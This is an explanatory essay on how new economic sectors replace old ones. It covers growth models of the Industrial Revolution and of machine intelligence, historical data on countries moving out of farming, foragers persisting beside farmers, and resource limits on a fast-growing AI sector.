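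The model also assumes that the new sector's value share can rise. Farms and factories make the same good, so factory output never becomes cheaper relative to farm output, however much is produced. In John Laitner's similar 1997 model, the two technologies make different goods, and one takes over only if people's spending shifts in a particular way as they get richer. Hansen and Prescott see it as an advantage that their model doesn't need this assumption. But cotton yarn did get much cheaper relative to food, so an explanation of the actual transition has to include why spending shifted.

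### The date of the transition is an assumption

Nobody can measure the productivity of an unused technology, so Hansen and colleagues set factory productivity in 1745 at 25, the smallest whole number at which factories are profitable. They then let it grow by 10% every 25 years until 1870, because faster growth would have made population growth start falling too soon. With a starting value of 20 and the same growth rate, factories would have opened more than fifty years later.

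The model therefore can't explain why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did. It does show that an economy can stagnate for centuries and then take off without any sudden invention or change in behaviour, as long as factory productivity keeps rising until it reaches the threshold. Hansen and Prescott suggest that government policy can hold factory productivity down, and that this may be why industry began in England instead of China, where useful knowledge may have been greater. This is plausible, but without a measure of factory productivity (A_S) in either country, the model is consistent with almost any date for the takeoff.

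Once population growth slows, factories also have to keep improving to remain dominant. HSE's notes show, for a version without capital, that farms stop getting more crowded when the population is constant, so a land technology that improved faster than factories would eventually dominate the economy again. This doesn't happen at growth rates close to the draft's.

### Explaining progress from within

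Oded Galor and David Weil published a model in 2000 meant to explain technological progress itself. In HSE's summary, technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated. Parents choose between having more children and educating the ones they have, and the return to education is higher when technology is changing quickly.

At first, people are so poor that feeding themselves limits how many children they can have. Slow technological progress lets the population grow, and a larger population speeds up progress, which allows still more children. Eventually parents have enough to live on, and further progress raises their consumption as well. When progress becomes fast enough, educating children becomes worthwhile, so parents have fewer of them. Better-educated people then improve technology even faster, although population growth slows.

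This explains the fall in population growth that Hansen and Prescott assume. But Galor and Weil's model has no separate sector that later becomes profitable. The whole economy speeds up together, much as in Kremer's account. The first sign of a transition would be faster progress, followed by more schooling and smaller families. The timing depends on the model's own assumptions about how strongly population and education affect progress.

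The need for food can also delay industry directly. In *The Food Problem and the Evolution of International Income Levels*, Gollin, Parente and Rogerson argue that poor countries industrialise late because they need so much of their land and labour to feed themselves. Suppose each person needs one unit of food and a farm worker produces 1.25. Then 80% of workers have to farm, however good the factories are. If each farm worker produced 2.5, only 40% would.

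Another doubling frees only 20% of the workforce, and the one after that 10%. This helps explain why Gollin and colleagues find farm productivity largely irrelevant in the very long run, when a country's ability to catch up depends mainly on its productivity outside farming. Their paper *The Role of Agriculture in Development* uses the same kind of model to explain why countries industrialise at different dates and why the process is slow. These differences matter because average income in the richest countries is about 35 times that in the poorest. A country that can import food, as Britain did, depends less on its own farms.

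Hansen and Prescott's model has no such problem, since factories produce the same good as farms. In their model, a temporary rise in farm productivity can delay the arrival of factories by raising wages. Gollin and colleagues' model, in which higher farm productivity makes industry start earlier, seems closer to the experience of poor countries, where new factories cannot produce a substitute for food.

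### Machine workers that wait until they are cheap

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) applies a similar threshold to machines. Ordinary computers help people do their jobs, whereas machine intelligence can do the jobs instead. In the model, firms build no machine workers while people are cheaper. Once machines become cheaper, firms build as many as they can profitably employ.

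The yearly cost of a machine worker is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling, because the owner's machine loses value as new ones get cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10% and prices fall at a continuous rate of 35% a year. The machine costs about $45,000 a year, so a firm would rather hire a person who does the same work for $40,000. Two years later, when the price has halved, the firm would choose the machine. High wages therefore speed up the adoption of machine workers, whereas in Hansen and Prescott's model they delay factories, which need workers.

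Hanson's production function is:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

L is the number of workers, human or machine, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. To keep the results conservative, he chose exponents that add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He also assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year.

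Before machine workers arrive, these numbers give:

growth = (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

Afterwards, labour becomes one more input that gets cheaper with computers. Its exponent of 0.25 joins the 0.02 for ordinary computers:

growth = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs stay human, with an exponent of 0.05, it falls to 27 months. The same formulas show how much depends on computer prices:

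| Who does the work | Growth if computer prices halve every two years | Growth if computer prices stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Mostly machines, but some jobs stay human | 31% | 3.8% |
| Machines in every job | 45% | 4.3% |

If computer prices stay constant, full automation raises the economy's growth rate by only half. Hanson's tenfold acceleration therefore requires both full automation and computer prices that keep falling at their old pace. The size of the acceleration is also very sensitive to diminishing returns. When he raises the exponents by a fifth, and lowers general technological progress to keep the earlier growth rate about the same, the new doubling time falls to less than six months.

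In another version, technology improves with production experience. Reducing the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 is then enough to make growth accelerate without limit. A model this sensitive to a small change can't forecast growth reliably, though it does support the claim that machine labour could matter enormously.

Hanson also lets machines take over jobs one by one, starting with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. As in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time first. They eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless people keep an ever larger advantage in the last jobs.

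This threshold can matter even if machines never become cheaper. One model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) keeps the cost of a robot constant while ordinary technological progress raises wages. If capital's exponent is one third and a robot that does one person's job costs $1 million, firms start building robots once they have $500,000 of other equipment per worker. Below that level, another dollar of equipment adds more to output than a dollar spent on robots.

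Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, whether or not economic data suggest that this is close. This holds only if wages keep rising until then, and the conclusion gives no date. It implies that the absence of robots today is weak evidence about the future, just as the absence of factories would have been in 1740.

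### When every input can be reproduced

Growth speeds up once machines can replace workers because firms can then make more of every important input. Suppose that machines need no workers, and that each one produces A of its own cost in output every year. If people reinvest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of machines wears out, then:

output = A × K

growth rate = s × A − d

With A at 40%, s at 50% and d at 10%, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so growth can continue without technological progress.

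Now suppose that machines need workers, the workforce is constant and capital's exponent is one third. Each machine produces less as the number of machines per worker rises. Once there are about 2.8 times as many machines as at the start, each produces only 20% of its cost. Reinvesting half of that only replaces the machines that wear out, so growth stops unless technology improves.

Technological progress also has a much larger effect when machines need no workers. If A rises by 2% a year, it reaches 80% after 35 years, and growth is then 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek point out that the incentive to improve machines also becomes stronger, because a shortage of workers no longer limits what better machines can produce. People might save less, but this would not stop growth from accelerating under Trammell and Korinek's standard assumptions about saving.

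### What could delay adoption or cap growth

A scarce natural resource would restore the limit that land imposed on farming. If the resource's share of income stays constant, Trammell and Korinek's formula is:

growth rate = TFP growth / (1 − share of reproducible inputs)

With TFP growth of 1% a year, a constant population and a capital share of one third, the economy grows 1.5% a year. If machines replace workers and reproducible inputs receive 95% of income, leaving 5% for land and other resources, it grows 20% a year. Growth is much faster but no longer accelerates without limit. If other inputs are poor substitutes for the resource, the resource's share of income keeps rising and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the earth receives in sunlight.

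Consumption could also grow much more slowly than the stock of machines. Robots might build more robots while restaurants and nurseries still need people. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, 30% annual growth in the stock of machines raises consumption by only 10% a year. If capital and labor are complements, the remaining human work limits consumption, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

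Automating research alone might do even less in the long run. Using an estimate of returns to research from earlier work, Trammell and Korinek find that it would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could be much faster for a while, which might speed the arrival of machines that automate production. Trammell and Korinek also note that returns to research seem much higher in computer chips and software, so the estimate for the whole economy may be too low.

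Adoption could take longer than a list of today's jobs suggests, because people keep finding new kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek think this would delay full automation but not prevent it, since machines that matched every human ability could do the new work too. High interest rates would also delay it by raising the yearly cost of each machine, and governments could forbid or tax machine labour. A tax, unlike a shortage of land, would not limit what machines could produce, so the country that imposed it would lose more output as the machines improved.

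## How fast countries moved out of farming

In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, farms lose nearly all their workers within about three generations of the first factory. Real countries have moved at very different speeds. Just the middle part of the move, from half of all workers in farming to a fifth, took Britain nearly two centuries and South Korea about two decades.

### From half of all workers to a fifth

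| Country | Farming falls to 50% of workers | Falls to 20% | Years between | Farming's share of output at the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 1680 | 1870s | About 190 | A third, then 14% |
| United States | Mid-1860s | Early 1930s | Nearly 70 | A third, then 8% |
| Japan | About 1930 | About 1970 | 40 | 18%, then 6% |
| South Korea | About 1970 | About 1989 | 19 | 28%, then 9% |
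| China | About 2002 | Not yet in 2024 (22%) | More than 22 | 13%, then 7% in 2024 |

The British dates come from interpolating between figures in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024). The American dates are rougher, because they come from interpolating between a few figures on a personal blog (Hicks, *Share of US labor force working in agriculture*). The other figures in the table are commonly cited round numbers from national statistics, and could be off by a few years or percentage points. Japan's farming share fell below 50% twice, because many people returned to farming around the end of the Second World War. Counting from about 1950, its move out of farming took only 20 years.

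When farming falls from 50% to 20% of workers, the ratio of other workers to farmers rises from 1 to 4, and its natural logarithm rises by 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the number of years the fall took gives how much faster the non-farm workforce grew than the farm workforce each year. The difference was about 0.7 percentage points a year in Britain, 2 in the United States, 3.5 in Japan and 7 in South Korea. Measured in workers instead of output, the full coexistence period runs from 10% to 90% of workers outside farming. If the difference in growth rates stayed constant, this period would last just over three times as long as the fall from 50% to 20%, which is 60 years even at South Korea's pace.

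Farming's share of employment also fell unevenly in Britain. Shaw-Taylor estimates that farming employed 64% of men in 1601, 47% in 1701 and 43% in 1761. The share then hardly changed for half a century, while the cotton mills spread. Farming lost its dominance because other work grew faster. There were 1.7 times as many farm workers in 1851 as in 1600, but 57 times as many miners. The shift also varied widely across the country. In 1813–20 farming employed more than 70% of men in some places and less than 5% in others, with the lowest shares in London and on the coalfields.

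### What the percentages count

Shaw-Taylor counts adult men in England and Wales and keeps mining separate from farming. For 1600–1800 the evidence comes mainly from wills and inventories of dead people's goods, which farmers were 20 times as likely to leave as labourers. Sebastian Keibek corrected for this by comparing them with baptism registers, which cover all classes. The estimates are still somewhat uncertain, and the closing summary of Shaw-Taylor's article gives 43% for 1701 instead of 47%, which would put the 50% date about 15 years earlier.

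The World Bank's modern international series, which the International Labour Organization models for 1991 onwards, covers all women and men aged 15 or over who work for pay or profit, and its farming sector includes forestry and fishing. Older figures often give farming's share of the labour force, which also includes the unemployed. Our World in Data's *Number of people employed in agriculture* (2026) joins the World Bank series to historical sources and leaves out 1986–1990 to avoid a break between them. South Korea's share fell below 20% in those missing years. It has now almost stopped falling, going from 5.4% in 2020 to 5.1% in 2025, according to HistorySaid's *Korea Agriculture Employment 2020s*, which reproduces World Bank data.

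Farming's share of output usually means its share of value added, which differs from its share of spending. In *Growth and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) use the example of a cotton shirt, whose whole price counts as manufacturing in spending data but is partly credited to the farm that grew the cotton and the shop that sold the shirt in value-added data. They advise against treating these measures, or employment shares, as interchangeable. In the early United States, for instance, the share of workers in services rose a lot while services' share of value added barely changed.

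### Why latecomers moved faster

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s that late industrialisers can grow faster because they can borrow technology. British manufacturers had to develop the spinning machine and then wait decades for a good power loom. A South Korean company in 1970 could buy tested machines and hire engineers who knew how to run them. Each year's investment therefore created more productive jobs than it could have in eighteenth-century Britain.

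Foreign markets also removed the limit set by domestic demand. A factory that sells only at home depends on the incomes of poor local farmers, and its prices fall as it expands. South Korea's exporters were small relative to the world market, so they could grow for years before affecting world prices much. Export earnings paid for imported food and machinery, which made it easier for people to leave the land before farming became very productive. Foreign loans and high domestic saving paid for factories faster than the first few firms' profits could have.

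In China, the share of workers in farming fell from about two-thirds in 1980 to about one-third some three decades later. The shift sped up during booms and stalled during recessions, which suggests that the supply of other jobs often determined how fast workers left farming.

However, a late start does not guarantee a fast move, and the table contains only countries that succeeded. More than two-fifths of India's workers were still in farming in the early 2020s, although Indian firms could buy much of the same machinery. Spain and Italy did not reach England's 1650 level until the twentieth century, according to Shaw-Taylor, even though they had been able to copy British methods for generations.

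### Early deindustrialisation

The economist Dani Rodrik argued in 2016 that many developing countries are running out of opportunities to industrialise. In Western European countries such as Britain and Sweden, manufacturing's share of employment peaked at an average income of around $14,000, in 1990 prices. In India and much of Africa, it seems to have peaked at around $700. He attributes this to trade and technology. Better machines elsewhere lower the world price of manufactures, so factories in countries without strong manufacturing exports lose customers to imports. The factories that survive need fewer workers. People still leave farming, but many of them go into street trading and other services where productivity grows slowly.

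East Asian exporters largely escaped this pattern, and it is not universal elsewhere. HumanProgress reports that between 1991 and 2018 industry's share of employment rose from 14% to 21% in Bangladesh, from 15% to 25% in India and from 12% to 26% in Vietnam. These figures weaken the claim that late industrialisation has become impossible. They are less direct evidence against Rodrik's argument, because industry normally includes construction and he was writing about manufacturing. Construction jobs do move workers out of farming, but productivity rarely rises as quickly on building sites as in export factories.

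Some people who leave farming do not enter another sector. *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, by Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie, covers 48 mostly developing economies between 1990 and 2018 and finds that the fraction of people with any job falls substantially as farming shrinks. Employment shares do not show this fall because they count only people with jobs, so a falling farm share is weak evidence that a new sector is employing the people who leave farming.

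### Why people move more slowly than output

In every row of the table, farming's share of output is well below its share of workers. When half of China's workers were still in farming, they produced about 13% of output. The other half produced 87%, so output per worker was nearly seven times as high outside farming. In South Korea in 1970, it was about 2.6 times as high.

In 2014, Douglas Gollin, David Lagakos and Michael Waugh measured this farm productivity gap for more than a hundred countries. In developing countries, workers outside farming typically produced three to four times as much value as farm workers. Part of the gap arose because farm workers worked fewer hours and had less schooling. Even with both differences adjusted for, workers outside farming produced about twice as much.

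People may stay in farming despite higher earnings elsewhere because moving is expensive and risky. Migrants need housing and money to live on while they look for work, and they leave behind relatives who would help them in a bad year. Some of the gain from moving also comes a generation later. Budi-Ors finds that migrants' children are less likely to work in farming than the children of those who stayed, and have more education and higher earnings. A farmer who compares only this year's wages would miss much of that gain.

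The other answer is that the people who stay are better suited to farming and would not earn the average urban wage if they moved. If costs hold people back, moving more of them would raise output, as Anderson and Ponnusamy (2022) expect, but there is much less to gain if people have mostly sorted themselves by skill. The gap could also reflect better equipment outside farming. This is hard to check because good data on the capital that individual farms and firms use are scarce, as Lagakos and Shu (2023) note in *The Role of Micro Data in Understanding Structural Transformation*. A measured gap of two therefore does not prove that a farm worker could double their output by moving to town.

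### New generations in new work

A country can move out of farming without any farmer changing jobs, if farmers' children take other work. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo measured how much of the shift happened this way in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (2020). They used censuses and surveys from 52 countries to track men aged 25 to 59, grouped by birth year. On average, the fraction of men in farming shrank by 2.05% a year. Among men born in the same year, it shrank by only 0.83% a year. The remaining 60% of the decline came from younger men replacing older ones.

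Countries differed widely from the average. In Brazil, most of the decline came from men who left farming during their working lives. In Indonesia, hardly any generation moved out of farming as it aged, and the national share in farming fell because each new generation was less likely to farm than the last.

Some of this may be due to age rather than generation, since a man of 50 probably finds it harder to switch than a man of 28. Age, birth year and calendar year are tied together, so separating their effects requires an assumption. Porzio and colleagues assume that age makes no difference in the first years of a career, which lowers the part due to generations from 60% to 38%. The 38% is the better estimate of how much young people's different skills or preferences mattered, but the 60% is more relevant to the speed of the transition, because it measures how much of the change happened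 only as people retired, whatever had kept them from switching.

*Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017) reports a similar result for all sectors in 47 countries. More than half of the movement between sectors came from younger generations working in different sectors from older ones. Half of the moves people made during their careers happened by age 30, and most by 40.

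Schooling explains part of the difference between generations. In Porzio and colleagues' data, an extra year of school is associated with about 10% less farm employment in a generation. In Mozambique, schooling stagnated for children who grew up during the 1964–75 war of independence, and they were more likely to farm as adults. Across all countries, rising education would account for almost 40% of the move out of farming if wages and prices stayed fixed. But farm wages and food prices rise when people leave, which encourages others to stay. Including this effect lowers the estimate to about 20%.

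Education is both a cause of the transition and a response to it. As high-yielding crops spread from the 1960s onward and farms needed fewer workers, children in the affected countries stayed in school longer. *Human capital growth* (Porzio and Rossi, 2022) attributes about half of the growth in workers' skills to such responses.

In a model by Hobijn, Schoellman and Vindas, presented in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation* (Vindas Quesada, 2019), the difficulty of changing careers speeds up the shift to growing industries rather than slowing it. Young people know that switching later will be hard, so they enter growing industries early, expecting higher wages there. The result depends on their correctly predicting which industries will grow.

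If farming shrinks only because retiring farmers aren't replaced, the length of careers limits how fast its share of the workforce can fall. Suppose careers last 40 years, farmers are spread evenly across ages, and no new workers enter farming. Farming's share of a constant workforce would then take 24 years to fall from 50% to 20%. In South Korea it took about 19 years, so some farmers must have changed jobs, farmers must have been older than other workers, or the workforce must have grown.

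### What carries over to AI

For a sector that doubles every year, the coexistence period is less than seven years. Only about a sixth of a workforce with 40-year careers retires in that time. If an AI sector had to recruit workers as factories did, it could not sustain growth nearly that fast.

An AI sector can copy software instead of training people, and investors can direct new capital to it within a year or two. On this argument, the speed at which people adapt limits AI only where they must change jobs or firms must reorganise before anyone can use it. The history of farming gives this argument some support, because farming's share of output fell well before its share of workers did.

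However, the exception could cover most of the economy. A hospital that adopts AI has to decide which staff will check its recommendations and who is responsible for mistakes, and it may have to retrain people who have done the job the same way for 20 years. Displaced workers also matter for total output, even if the AI sector doesn't need them. In Jones and Tonetti's example of unlimited cognitive work, the gain in GDP more than doubles if those workers all move to the remaining human tasks. Slow retraining would therefore reduce the gain to the whole economy without stopping the growth of AI.

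New firms can replace old ones that do not change, just as farmers' children could take other jobs while their parents kept farming. A new company can organise its work around AI from the start, and one generation of firms can replace another much faster than one generation of workers replaces the last. This argument is good for software or advertising but weaker for hospitals, banks and power companies, where a new firm needs licences, buildings and customers' trust before it can take over much business.

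Workers may also find it harder to plan ahead than farmers' children did. A Korean teenager in 1975 could reasonably expect factory and office jobs to last a whole career. An accountant who retrains today cannot count on the next occupation lasting that long, and might sensibly wait. The model in which switching costs speed up the transition would then not apply, because it depends on people foreseeing where wages will rise.

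An old way of working can also lose its dominance without many people leaving it. Vindas Quesada finds that the share of American workers in routine occupations fell by 28% between 1968 and 2018, yet the fraction of the population in those jobs stayed flat for most of the period. More people took paid work, and the additional workers went into other occupations. AI could in principle grow alongside existing jobs in the same way, as English industry grew while the farm workforce was still expanding, but only if it mainly adds new output. If it takes over existing work instead, people will have to change jobs faster than in any recorded move out of farming.

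## How long older ways of producing lasted beside newer ones

An old way of producing can lose its dominance and still last for centuries, or even grow. There have been four main outcomes, which these commonly cited round figures illustrate:

| Outcome for the old way | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Its share shrinks while its output grows | World farming | Output nearly quadrupled between 1961 and 2020, while farming's share of world GDP fell to about 4% |
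| It shrinks in absolute terms | Foraging (living by hunting, gathering and fishing) | Several million people lived this way in 1500, and few live mainly by it now |
| Producers rebuild it with the new way's tools | Sea fishing | Boats with engines and sonar catch about 80 million tonnes a year, more than four times the 1950 catch |
| It disappears, or nearly so | Hand-weaving of cotton in Britain | There were about 240,000 weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s |

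An old sector can survive while losing most of its old methods. American farming produces far more than it did a century ago, with far fewer workers, but it now depends on tractors and factory-made fertiliser, and little is left of the way it used to be done.

### Farming's advance across Europe

In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza measured how fast farming spread from the Near East by comparing the radiocarbon dates of 53 early farming sites in Europe with each site's distance from the places where farming probably began. They found that farming advanced about one kilometre a year on average. In *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005), Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman repeated the analysis with 735 sites and found a rate of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year, which did not tend to rise or fall overall. Farming took more than 3,000 years to reach north-western Europe.

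Pinhasi and colleagues think that farmers mostly brought farming with them, and that foragers copying their neighbours played a smaller part. In their model, the farming population grows, some of each generation settle at a distance from their parents, and the frontier moves outwards:

speed = √(a × m/T) / (1 + a × T/2)

Here a is the population growth rate at the frontier, m is the average squared distance people move per generation, and T is the length of a generation. If a is 3.2% a year, m is 1,500 square kilometres and T is 32 years, the frontier moves 0.8 kilometres a year.

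This match with the observed speed doesn't rule out copying, which might have spread farming just as fast. Ancient DNA is better evidence. According to *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C*, crops and livestock arrived in Europe with a new population of north-western Anatolian ancestry. These people mixed with local foragers more in some regions than in others. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* concludes that foragers and farmers mostly had children within their own groups and that few foragers learned to farm.

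The steady advance counts against the premise that a new sector keeps its growth rate. If a frontier moves outwards at constant speed, the area behind it grows with the square of time, so the area's annual growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years since the start. That is 0.2% a year after 1,000 years and 0.07% after 3,000, even if the population at the frontier still grows by 3% a year. The overall rate falls because only the edge has room to grow, and the edge becomes a smaller part of the whole. Hanson's fitted growth rate for farming, 0.076% a year, is about what one would expect if farming grew fast locally but took a long time to cross continents.

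In any one valley, the change from foraging to farming should have been much quicker. If the number of foragers stays constant and the number of farmers grows by 3.2% a year, farmers go from 10% to 90% of the population in about 137 years (4.39/0.032). But in at least one place, foragers and farmers seem to have coexisted for far longer.

### Fishers and farmers in one cave

People buried their dead in the Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, both before farming reached central Europe around 5500 BC and long afterwards. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe* (2013), Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues studied the remains of 29 people from the cave. They dated the bones, tested them for chemical traces of diet and read the mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers.

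The later burials date from about 4000 to 2900 BC. Of the 22 people whose diet is known, 13 ate mainly land animals, probably livestock, and 9 ate mostly freshwater fish. All nine fish-eaters had maternal lineages typical of Europe's earlier foragers, compared with only three of the 11 farmers whose lineages could be identified. Bollongino and colleagues conclude that foragers and farmers lived near each other, with a clear cultural boundary between them, some 2,000 years after farming arrived.

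The foragers and farmers may have traded and sometimes intermarried. In many recent societies, foragers exchange meat for their neighbours' starchy food. Forager women sometimes marry into farming villages, but farming women rarely marry foragers because they see it as a loss of status. The lineages in the cave fit this pattern, though finds from northern Germany and Scandinavia suggest that farming women sometimes joined foragers.

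The sample has only nine fish-eaters, and some could have been close relatives who shared a maternal lineage. Radiocarbon dating can also make fish-eaters look older than they are, but that error would mean foraging lasted even longer. More seriously, the cave has no dated burials from the region's first 1,500 years of farming, so the fish-eaters' ancestors might have farmed for a time and then gone back to fishing. The boundary between foragers and farmers was also less strict than maternal DNA alone suggests. Mark Lipson and colleagues reported in 2017 that one of the fish-eaters had mostly forager ancestry but also a substantial amount from farmers.

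### Foragers' share of land and people

In *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), the ArchaeoGLOBE Project asked 255 archaeologists how people had used land in 146 regions across the world over the past 10,000 years. By their estimates, people foraged on no more than 20% of the land in 40% of regions by 8,000 years ago. That share of regions rose to 63% by 3,000 years ago and 73% by 1850. In 1850, people still foraged on at least 1% of the land in nearly half of all regions.

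Foraging declined at very different times across regions. In south-west Asia it declined between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago. In some other regions it declined gradually from about 4,000 years ago, and elsewhere it hardly declined until after 3,000 years ago. In some places farming and foraging continued side by side, either because different peoples practised them or because the same people switched with the seasons. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they are weakest for south-east Asia and for central and west Africa, where archaeologists have done less work.

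Foragers' share of population fell much earlier than their share of land. Before farming, everyone was a forager. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* puts the population then at about four million, while *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* cites estimates of 5 to 10 million. If the number of foragers stayed between 4 and 10 million after farming began, farmers became the majority when world population passed 8 to 20 million, which widely used estimates date to between about 4000 and 2400 BC.

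Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann and Pallua (2014), in *Sociometabolic transitions defining the Anthropocene*, use what they call a "toy" model to put this crossover, when farmers began to outnumber foragers, much later, in the last centuries BC. Their date seems too late. World population was at least 100 million by then, so a crossover would require at least 50 million foragers, five times the highest of these estimates of world population before farming. Farmers had also already taken much of the best land.

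Foragers made up about 1% of the world's people in 1500, or 4 to 5 million, by a common estimate. Lee and Daly write in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers* that foragers still occupied a third of the globe. These figures imply that forager land had about a fiftieth as many people per square kilometre as the rest. They also suggest that foragers were roughly as numerous in 1500 as before farming began, so their share had fallen mainly because farmers multiplied. The 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since nobody counted the people of the Americas and many groups both foraged and gardened.

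The number of foragers fell steeply only after 1500. Lee and Daly write that by 2000, most former foragers had settled under state administration, and hundreds of thousands of their descendants were a generation or two removed from foraging. Even if all those descendants had still foraged, they would have made up less than 0.02% of the world's population.

### Farming in an industrial world

Farming has kept far more workers than foraging did. Together with forestry and fishing, it produces about 4% of world output and employs about a quarter of all workers. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that its real value added rose by 89% between 2000 and 2022, while its workforce fell from about a billion people to about 890 million. These figures don't show how farming methods changed.

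Small farms have lasted too. The FAO estimates that the world has more than 600 million farms, about five in six of them smaller than two hectares. These small farms have about 12% of farmland but grow roughly a third of the world's food. This comparison makes them look more productive than they are, because much of the land on large farms is poor pasture, but small farms do generally use more labour per hectare.

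Small farms can survive even where large ones produce more per worker. Family members need little supervision, and a plot provides food when other work runs out. If there are few good jobs in town, a family gives up little in wages by keeping another member on the farm. Many smallholders also earn part of their income elsewhere. A small farm's survival may therefore reflect poor alternatives as much as efficient farming.

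### What keeps an old way alive

An old way of producing lasts longest where it uses resources that the new one doesn't use. At the Blätterhöhle, the farmers didn't eat much fish, so the fishers hardly competed with them for food. *Population interconnectivity over the past 120,000 years explains distribution and diversity* finds that ecology mainly determines where foragers live in central Africa today. In the paper's model, the region could have supported at least 160,000 foragers throughout the past 120,000 years, despite large changes in climate.

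An old way of life can also last by trading goods that the new one lacks. In East Africa, Okiek foragers traditionally supplied honey to Maasai herders, and foragers in southern Asia have exchanged furs, medicinal plants and rattan for rice and metal, in some cases for millennia. Farming has had a much stronger position beside industry than the Okiek had beside herders, because people still need crops and animal products even though factories can make fertiliser and tractors, and they buy more food as the population grows.

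Some people prefer an older way of producing even when they know the alternative. The Toba of northern Argentina travelled to plantations each year to earn cash, then returned to forage in the marshes, which they regarded as a refuge from exploitation. In Amazonia, farming had replaced foraging several thousand years ago, but many groups took up foraging again after the European conquest, finding that a mobile life made them harder to exploit.

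Customers' preferences can also keep older ways of producing in use. Some buyers pay more for handwoven cloth, and since 1993 a British law has reserved the name Harris Tweed for cloth that islanders in the Outer Hebrides weave by hand at home. Laws protect small farms more directly in India, where many states limit how much land one owner can hold, and in China, where rural land belongs to village collectives and families cannot sell it.

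Subsidies can also protect the old sector, and they become more affordable as it shrinks. If farming is 1% of output, a subsidy equal to half its value added costs everyone else only about 0.5% of their income. Government support for farmers in 54 countries came to more than $600 billion a year in 2021–23, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Much of this money goes to large farms, so it does more to preserve domestic farming than smallholders. Subsidies also depend on voters or rulers who care enough about farming to pay for them.

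### What ends it

Competing with farmers for land has been especially dangerous for foragers, because farmers live much more densely and can usually settle and defend a fertile valley in greater numbers. Lee and Daly point out that foragers also found it harder to resist centrally organised colonial powers because leaders in small foraging bands could persuade people but not command them.

Conquest and disease could end foraging quickly. The Selk'nam, also called the Ona, had lived in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, for thousands of years when sheep ranchers began to take their land in the 1880s. Killings and epidemics reduced them from perhaps 4,000 people to a few hundred within about three decades.

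People also leave an old way of producing because something better is available. On most farms in industrial countries, workers or their children moved to better-paid jobs. The change was harsher for the hand weavers, because power looms drove down the price of their work before many of them had found anything else. Among twentieth-century foragers, choice is often hard to separate from force, since the same outsiders who brought schools and clinics also took land. Cultural Survival, a group that campaigns for indigenous peoples, describes the Raute as willing and even ingenious in trying to adapt, but unable to rely on others to respect their land rights.

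### Why the survivors are misleading

The foragers whom anthropologists studied in the twentieth century are a biased sample, because they mostly held land that farmers did not want. Their survival is weak evidence that foragers could usually live beside farmers for thousands of years, and their way of life is a poor guide to how foragers lived when they still had the best land. The peoples of North America's north-west coast, for example, depended entirely on wild food, but they had rich fisheries and lived in large settlements with chiefs, commoners and slaves.

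*Is the Spatial Distribution of Mankind's Most Basic Economic Traits Determined* uses climate and soil to predict which places are suitable for foraging. The predicted places include rainforests, deserts and the Arctic, as expected, but also the lower Ganges, the Mekong delta and much of Japan. This may be because the model counts fishing as foraging, but these places could also have supported many foragers before farmers filled them.

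Anyone who cites surviving foragers to argue that a human economy could persist beside machines has to say which resources the machines would leave unused. Remoteness is not enough to protect a resource, because a new sector's needs can change. Farmers had little use for much of the Arctic and the Australian desert, but mining companies later found plenty to extract there.

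## What a fast-growing sector must obtain from the old economy

A new sector can grow only as fast as it can get what it needs. British mills needed raw cotton, coal and food for their workers, while AI companies need electricity, chips, skilled workers and money. Much of this comes from the slower-growing old economy, and if the new sector runs short, its growth will slow.

### A sector that needs a slow-growing input

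Suppose the new sector doubles its output every year, and each unit of output takes a fixed amount of electricity. The country's electricity supply grows by 3% a year. At first the sector uses 1% of the electricity, which accounts for 5% of its costs. At a constant price, other users' demand would also grow by 3% a year, but they halve their use if the price quadruples.

| Year | Share of electricity the sector needs | Price of electricity (start = 1) | Electricity's share of the sector's costs |
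|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.1 | 6% |
| 5 | 28% | 1.9 | 9% |
| 6 | 54% | 4.6 | 19% |
| 7 | 104% | – | – |

The seventh doubling is impossible because it would take more electricity than the country produces. Once the sector uses nearly all the supply, it can grow by only 3% a year. After three years the price has risen by only about 14%, which gives little warning that less than four years of fast growth remain.

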